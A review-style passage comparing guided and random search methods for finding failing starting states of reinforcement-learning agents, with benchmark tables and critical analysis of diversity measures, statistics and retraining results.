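INDAGO scores starting states only by how likely the agent is to fail from them. In the parking task, this led to many failures from similar starts. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, ran INDAGO 50 times and grouped the failing starts by similarity. The median entropy of the groups was zero, so in a typical run all the failing starts fell into one group.

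Their extension, INDAGO-Nexus, scores each candidate on the surrogate's predicted chance of failure and on its distance from the starts already selected. The search keeps the *Pareto front*, which is the set of candidates for which no other candidate is at least as good on both scores and better on one. From this set, it can select either the start with the highest predicted chance of failure or the *knee point*, beyond which a small gain in one score means a large loss in the other.

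Suppose three candidates have predicted failure probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, and diversity scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. All three are on the front. INDAGO would choose the first. The knee point is the second, which has a slightly lower predicted failure probability than the first but a much higher diversity score.

To count *unique failures*, the researchers grouped the trajectories of the failed rollouts and counted the groups. The table gives medians over 50 runs.

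| Agent | Unique failures, INDAGO | Unique failures, INDAGO-Nexus | Time to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 3 | 5.5 | 67% shorter |
| Parking | 5 | 7 | 18% shorter |
| Humanoid walker | 1 | 1 | 36% shorter |

INDAGO-Nexus found 83% more unique failures than INDAGO for the self-driving car and 40% more for parking. In parking, INDAGO still found more failures in total, 14.5 against 10, but they were less varied. The 83% increase is less certain than it looks, because the middle half of the INDAGO-Nexus runs spanned six unique failures, more than twice the difference between the medians.

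For the humanoid, INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure sooner than INDAGO, but its failures were no more varied, and it found only one in a typical run, against INDAGO's two. Bartlett and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task. Their measure of variety may also have contributed, because they grouped the humanoid's trajectories only by its vertical movement, so falls forwards and backwards could be grouped together.

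The best settings also differed between agents. The paper recommends the knee point overall, but for the self-driving car, choosing the highest predicted chance of failure found 50 failures in one version, 6 of them unique, though it took much longer to find the first. According to *DreamTest* (2026), a later version of INDAGO-Nexus compared five kinds of surrogate on the same three agents and found that the best one depended on the environment. *DreamTest* itself uses a *world model*, which learns how the environment changes from step to step, instead of predicting failure directly.

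### Regret in simulated football

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduced MADRID and used it to test TiZero, an agent that trained for 45 days to control a team in an eleven-a-side football simulator. MADRID scores starting positions by regret, because even a team that plays well can get a low return or concede a goal from a hopeless position.

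MADRID estimates the best possible result with a set of *reference policies*. From the same position, it compares a reference policy's results against TiZero with TiZero's results against a copy of itself. If a reference policy scores in six of ten rollouts and TiZero scores in two, the estimated regret is 0.4 goals per rollout, and the position is worth keeping because a better result was possible. If neither ever scores, the estimated regret is zero, even if TiZero's result looks poor.

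The search alters the positions of the ball and the players, and stores the resulting arrangements in an archive like that of MAP-Elites. Each cell of the archive corresponds to an area of the pitch and a reference policy, and keeps the arrangement with the highest regret. The finished archive shows where on the pitch TiZero does worse than another policy would. The search exposed tactical errors such as own goals and running offside.

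A reference policy that is weaker than TiZero overall can still reveal a mistake if it handles that one situation well. But if all the reference policies make the same mistake as TiZero, the regret is zero and the search misses it.

### Many copies of one failure

Uesato and colleagues state that if a tester knew the failure probability of every start and wanted to see one failure in as few rollouts as possible, the best strategy would be to run the agent repeatedly from the start most likely to fail. Finding a second kind of failure doesn't help meet this goal, which explains why failure searches tend to keep finding the same kind. Their method avoids relying on one start by drawing new candidates for every rollout.

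MDPFuzz does not put crashing starts back in its pool, but it keeps the starts it mutated to produce them. If one of these is highly sensitive, the search will probably pick it again and may produce nearly the same crash. He and colleagues tested for this clustering on ACAS Xu, a system that steers aircraft away from collisions, by dividing the state space into a fine grid and counting the cells that contained crashes. MDPFuzz found 183 crashes in 9 cells, about 20 per cell, and CureFuzz found 268 in 17 cells, about 16 per cell. CureFuzz's novelty measure helped spread out the crashes, but most were still near another one.

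A search may also drift towards starting states that never occur in use. Validity checks don't prevent this, because they only test whether the task is possible. In CARLA, each alteration may move the surrounding cars only slightly, but 50 alterations may produce an arrangement that almost never occurs in real traffic.

In one of He and colleagues' tasks, three agents have to reach landmarks without bumping into each other. A generative method, apparently the diffusion-based one, found 185 crashes, and CureFuzz found 85. But most of the generative method's crashes began with agents near the edge of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. Whether the larger set is more useful depends on how often agents start near the edge in practice.

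Uesato and colleagues' weighting cannot easily correct a fuzzer's results for such a preference, because the probability of testing each start changes with every cycle. A tester with data on real use can still estimate how likely each failing start is and fix the failures from the most likely starts first.

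## Random and guided search compared at finding failures

Most of the evidence for guided search methods comes from their inventors, who chose the tasks, the settings and the rival methods. Kang and colleagues tested five guided methods under the same conditions: MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, the method that uses a diffusion model to generate starting states, and quality diversity testing. They also included random testing, which earlier comparisons had often left out. They ran each method five times in each of three environments, with a different random seed for each run and 12 hours per run on the same computer.

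The methods could change more of the starting state in some environments than in others. In MountainCar, they could change only the car's position, because the researchers fixed its speed to avoid impossible starts. In BipedalWalker, they could change all 15 numbers that describe the starting state, and in CARLA, they could change 63 of 66.

### Counting only avoidable crashes

A crash counted only if a second, separately trained agent completed the task from the same start. On random starts, this second agent never failed in MountainCar or BipedalWalker. In CARLA, it failed from 2.5% of them and the tested agent from 7.2%. If the tested agent also failed from every start where the second agent failed, the check would discard 2.5/7.2, or 35%, of its crashes from random starts. It may be impossible for any agent to complete the task from some of those discarded starts.

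The check probably rules out more crashes found by guided methods than by random testing, because a guided search moves towards difficult starts, where both agents are more likely to fail. A second agent that rarely fails from random starts may still fail from starts that a search has made difficult.

### Crashes in 12 hours

The table gives the average number of crashes per run, with the share of tests that ended in a crash in brackets.

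| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| Quality diversity | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| Diffusion model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

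MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments. Random testing came second in MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and fourth in CARLA.

MDPFuzz's lead over random testing is clear only in BipedalWalker, where it found 49% more crashes. In MountainCar it found 2% more, which is about as much as the totals varied between runs. In CARLA it found 85% more on average, but the standard deviation of its crash count was about 160, or 55% of the mean, so its lead of 134 crashes is only 1.9 times the standard error of that lead.

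Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz's lead is statistically significant, but they give one result per method, apparently for all three environments together. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which could not have reached significance in any one environment, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value with five pairs of runs is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625.

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz did not search for the full 12 hours. They discard starts from their pools so readily that they ran out within four hours in MountainCar and within eight in BipedalWalker. CureFuzz reported 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker run. Its initial pool also held 1,000 starts, which suggests that the program could report only one crash per start.

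### Why fast random tests are hard to beat

The number of crashes is the number of tests multiplied by the share of tests that crash. If a random test takes t seconds and guidance adds o seconds, a guided method finds more crashes than random testing only if its crash rate is more than

1 + o/t

times as high.

A random test took about 0.1 seconds in BipedalWalker and 18 seconds in CARLA. In BipedalWalker, quality diversity testing took about 0.33 seconds per test, 3.4 times as long as random testing. Its crash rate was only 3.1 times as high, so it found 9% fewer crashes in the same time. In CARLA, where the simulator used most of the time, quality diversity testing took only 9% longer per test and had a 36% higher crash rate, so it found 24% more crashes.

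Speed only partly explains random testing's success. In BipedalWalker, random starts crashed the agent more often per test than CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz or the diffusion model did, so random testing would have found more crashes even if the other methods' extra computation had taken no time. All three methods look for unfamiliar behaviour, but the agent can behave in an unfamiliar way without falling. Kang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for SeqDivFuzz, citing earlier evidence that reaching new states has little to do with finding crashes.

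The comparison also depends on how long the tests run. Kang and colleagues plotted the number of crashes against time and measured the area under each curve. A method that finds N crashes at a steady rate over 12 hours has an area of 6N. In BipedalWalker, random testing found 8,026 crashes and had an area of 48,439, very close to the 48,156 that a steady rate would give. Quality diversity testing found fewer crashes in total but had a larger area, 54,275. It must have been ahead for part of the run, so a tester with only a few hours might prefer it.

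### Equal numbers of tests

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, by the team that proposed quality diversity testing, rewrote MDPFuzz from scratch and compared it with random testing and with a simpler version that has no density model and keeps an altered start only if the agent's return falls. Each method was given 5,000 tests instead of a fixed time.

Both versions found more failures than random testing in six of seven tasks. This agrees with Kang and colleagues, who measured a higher crash rate per test for MDPFuzz.

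The exception was Lunar Lander, where all three methods did equally well. The agent failed from only about 0.5% of starts. The team ran it from 4 million evenly spaced starts and found the failures concentrated in certain regions, which should have helped a search that alters starts it found earlier. But 5,000 random tests would produce only about 25 failures, so the search may have had too little time to focus on those regions.

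MDPFuzz without its density model found at least as many failures as the full version in every task. It found 175% more in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system, and 33% more in CARLA. Calculating densities more than doubled the running time in every task except CARLA. None of the 20 combinations of settings tried for the density model made it worthwhile.

These results contradict the original MDPFuzz experiments, and faults in the original code may explain part of the difference. In the task with three agents and three landmarks, the program stored references to starting states instead of copies. The stored states changed as each episode ran, so the pool filled with final states, and altering those probably gave very short episodes. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of alterations changed nothing. After the team corrected the code and gave both versions equal time, the simpler version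 found more failures in three of the four original tasks, and full MDPFuzz did better only in CARLA.

Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of this replication. They describe its guidance as lightweight, so the method that ranked first in their benchmark was probably close to the simpler version.

### When two crashes count as different

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the trajectory differs. If a car hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, they therefore count two "unique" crashes. They argue that one might come from misjudging the obstacle and the other from reacting too slowly. But both crashes could also have the same cause, and the count would still be two.

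Random draws of continuous numbers almost never repeat, so almost every crash that random testing finds counts as unique under this rule. The effect is greatest in MountainCar, where starts differ in only one number. If the agent fails from every position in some narrow interval, each draw from that interval adds another unique crash. All 5,731 crashes could come from a few such intervals. Running the agent from 5,000 evenly spaced positions would reveal all but the narrowest intervals and take about six minutes at the speed of the random tests.

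### Counting kinds of crash

To measure variety, Kang and colleagues used the procedure of Bartlett and colleagues to group the crashes by similarity, with separate groupings for starting states and trajectories. The table gives the average number of groups.

| Method | BipedalWalker, starts | BipedalWalker, trajectories | CARLA, starts | CARLA, trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
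| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality diversity | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Diffusion model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

In BipedalWalker, random testing found almost as many kinds of crash behaviour as quality diversity testing, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. In CARLA, the diffusion model found the most. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also averaged more than random testing, but their standard deviations were 71% and 57% of their means.

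Kang and colleagues write that SeqDivFuzz found the most varied crash behaviour in BipedalWalker, with a score of 8, but their table lists 8.0 as its score for variety in starting states and 2.0 as its score for variety in behaviour. Their statistical comparison also puts random testing in the top group for varied behaviour and SeqDivFuzz in a lower one.

### Is 2.0 the lowest possible score?

Of the 36 averages in the full diversity table, 20 are exactly 2.0, with no variation between runs, and none is lower. These 20 include the behaviour scores of all six methods in MountainCar. This is probably because the grouping procedure cannot give a number below two.

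The procedure chooses the number of groups with the *silhouette score*. For each item, a is its average distance to the other members of its group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the overall score is the average over all items. If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75. The calculation needs a second group to measure b, so scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, part of a widely used machine-learning library, requires at least two. Biagiola and Tonella, whose diversity measures Bartlett and colleagues follow, also tried numbers of groups from two upwards. If this procedure receives a hundred nearly identical crashes, it still divides them into two groups.

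The rule for adding groups can also keep the result at two when there are more. Bartlett and colleagues accept a larger number only if it improves the silhouette score by at least 20%. If two groups score 0.60 and three score 0.66, the improvement is 10%, so the procedure stays at two. The highest possible score is 1, so if two groups already score more than 1/1.2, or about 0.83, no larger number can improve on them by 20%. The procedure could then miss many smaller differences within two widely separated groups.

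A score of 2.0 can therefore mean one kind of crash, two kinds, or two broad types with many varieties. Kang and colleagues conclude from MDPFuzz's score of 2.0 in CARLA that its crashes are very similar. The MDPFuzz replication gives some independent support, because its two-dimensional map of CARLA failures showed tight clusters for the fuzzers and a wider spread for random search. However, each CARLA start in that study consisted of 406 numbers, and reducing these to two dimensions can distort the distances between starts.

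The higher scores also need careful interpretation. Bartlett and colleagues added zeros to the end of shorter trajectories to make them all the same length. If Kang and colleagues did the same, two identical falls at step 60 and step 240 could end up in different groups because one has 180 more zeros. Kang and colleagues inspected four BipedalWalker crashes from two groups. In one group, the robot fell forwards after losing its support at low speed, and in the other it fell backwards. This supports the grouping, but four crashes from two groups are limited evidence when there are about 16 groups.

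The number of crashes may also affect the number of groups. In BipedalWalker, the three methods with 13 or more groups each found over 7,000 crashes, while the three with a score of 2.0 found about 1,000 or fewer. A fairer comparison would draw 97 crashes at random from each method, the number SeqDivFuzz found, and group them all together.

### Different starts, similar crashes

The methods had hardly any crash-causing starting states in common. Kang and colleagues conclude that the methods explore different regions and recommend combining methods, for example MDPFuzz with quality diversity testing.

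The lack of overlap is weak evidence for this. Two runs of random testing would also share almost no starting states if the states contain continuous numbers, even though both sample the same regions. The overlap between two runs of one method would provide a baseline. A direct test of the recommendation would run two methods for six hours each and compare their combined crashes with those found in 12 hours by either method alone.

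The benchmark also suggests that the methods find many crashes that look alike. The researchers trained classifiers to predict a crash from 25 steps of the robot's observations and actions. They trained each classifier on crashes from one method and tested it on crashes from every method. Accuracy was above 95% in most cases, which would be surprising if each method found its own kinds of crash.

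Accuracy overstates the similarity, because about 70% of the examples were normal episodes. The classifier trained on crashes found by random search was 93.17% accurate on examples from CureFuzz, but it missed about 22% of the crashes among them. Nearly all its errors were missed crashes, since it raised false alarms on only 0.24% of the normal episodes. The classifier trained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes was at least 96.33% accurate on examples from every method.

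### Using the crashes to repair an agent

If a varied set of crashes exposes more of an agent's weaknesses, training on it should also fix more of those weaknesses. Kang and colleagues tested this only in BipedalWalker, because training in CARLA would have taken more than a month. For each method, they mixed 10,000 steps from crashes with 90,000 steps from ordinary training, however many crashes the method had found. Each crash step was ten times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary step, so crashes supplied just over half of the training examples.

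They then tested each repaired agent for another 12 hours with every method, and also ran it from the 1,000 random starts on which the original agent had failed 16 times. The percentages in the table are changes in the number of crashes. The last two columns are calculated from the published failure rates, assuming that the rate of new failures is a share of all 1,000 starts.

| Source of the crashes | Tested by the same method | Tested by quality diversity | Tested by random starts | Old failures fixed | New failures |
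|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −51.2% | −8.1% | 10 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −59.3% | −10.7% | 12 | 9 |
| Quality diversity | −41.5% | −41.5% | +15.1% | 12 | 15 |
| Diffusion model | −14.1% | +2.9% | +27.6% | 14 | 11 |
| CureFuzz | 0.0% | −57.7% | +47.8% | 12 | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −79.5% | −17.5% | 14 | 14 |

When each method tests the agent retrained on its own crashes, quality diversity testing shows the largest reduction in crashes, 41.5% against 8.1% for random testing. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the crashes it finds. But when quality diversity testing is used to test every retrained agent, training on random crashes gives a larger reduction, 51.2%, and only training on the diffusion model's crashes gives a smaller one than 41.5%. The 41.5% therefore reflects how easily this test's crash count falls more than how useful its crashes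 are for training. Random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes after the agent was retrained on quality diversity crashes than before.

Only SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the count in all six tests, by 2.0% to 79.5%, although the paper's text gives 17.5% as the smallest reduction. In BipedalWalker, its crashes came from the most varied starts but had the minimum score for varied behaviour, so varied starts may matter more for repair than varied falls. Crashes from random search and MDPFuzz reduced the count in every test except the SeqDivFuzz one, where it rose from 85 to 98 and 105 respectively. With such small numbers, some of the rise could be chance.

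On the 1,000 random starts, every repair fixed most of the old failures but caused about as many new ones. Training on random crashes gave the worst result, with 20 new failures and ten fixed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. The failure rate rose after training on crashes from random testing, CureFuzz and quality diversity testing. (Kang and colleagues' text names the diffusion model instead of quality diversity, but their table shows an improvement for the diffusion model.)

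The repair results have no error bars, and their starting counts do not match the main comparison. Quality diversity testing found 2,418 crashes before repair but 7,330 in the main comparison, with the same agent and the same 12 hours. Its totals in the main comparison varied by only 3.4% between runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With so large a difference unexplained, the 41.5% reduction is hard to interpret.

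### Altered kitchens in a cooperative game

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, compared optimised and random starts in Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in a pot, dish out the soup and serve it. The kitchen normally starts with empty counters and pots. Wang and Liu made up to three changes to it, such as putting an onion or a dish on a counter, or onions in a pot. The cooks could have produced all these arrangements themselves, so every altered start is reachable.

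Their search uses the gradients of the agent's network, so it is not a black-box method. It records some ordinary games, then estimates how much each possible change would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions. It combines the changes with the largest estimated effects, excluding those that occurred often in the recorded games. Evaluating a change requires no new rollouts, which account for most of the computation in a fuzzer.

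Wang and Liu compared optimised starts with two random baselines. One baseline drew from all the permitted changes, and the other excluded the common ones, as the search did. They tested two types of agent in six kitchens, with five trained agents of each type and 100 games from every altered start. The optimised starts reduced the average score more than either baseline did in every kitchen. Random starts also did more damage when common changes were excluded, so part of the effect comes from unfamiliarity alone. Starts optimised against one agent lowered the scores of others more than random starts did, though less than starts optimised against those agents.

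The table shows results for four of the kitchens. The first three score columns are for agents that had extra training from the normal start, and the last three are for agents that Wang and Liu retrained on a mixture of normal, random and optimised starts.

| Kitchen | Normal | Random | Optimised | Retrained, normal | Retrained, random | Retrained, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 342 | 88 | 37 | 373 | 270 | 197 |
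| Cross | 400 | 36 | 5 | 460 | 279 | 196 |
| Double Rings | 325 | 54 | 39 | 373 | 190 | 138 |
| Matrix | 321 | 47 | 11 | 336 | 209 | 108 |

Before retraining, random changes alone reduced the agents' scores in these kitchens by between 74% and 91%, so a tester could have discovered that the agents were fragile without the search. The search becomes more useful after retraining, when the agent in Cross still scores 279 points under random changes but 196 under optimised ones.

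The comparison uses the average of ten optimised starts per agent and the average of 40 random ones. A tester who wants the single worst start could run all 40 random ones and keep the lowest-scoring one. The averages do not show whether that start would be as damaging as an optimised one.

Retraining worked much better here than the repairs in BipedalWalker, and the agents improved from the normal start as well. The training was also far more extensive. Wang and Liu first taught the agents to act in altered kitchens much as they did in normal ones, then let them play for another 8 million steps, whereas Kang and colleagues made 50,000 small updates using only stored data.
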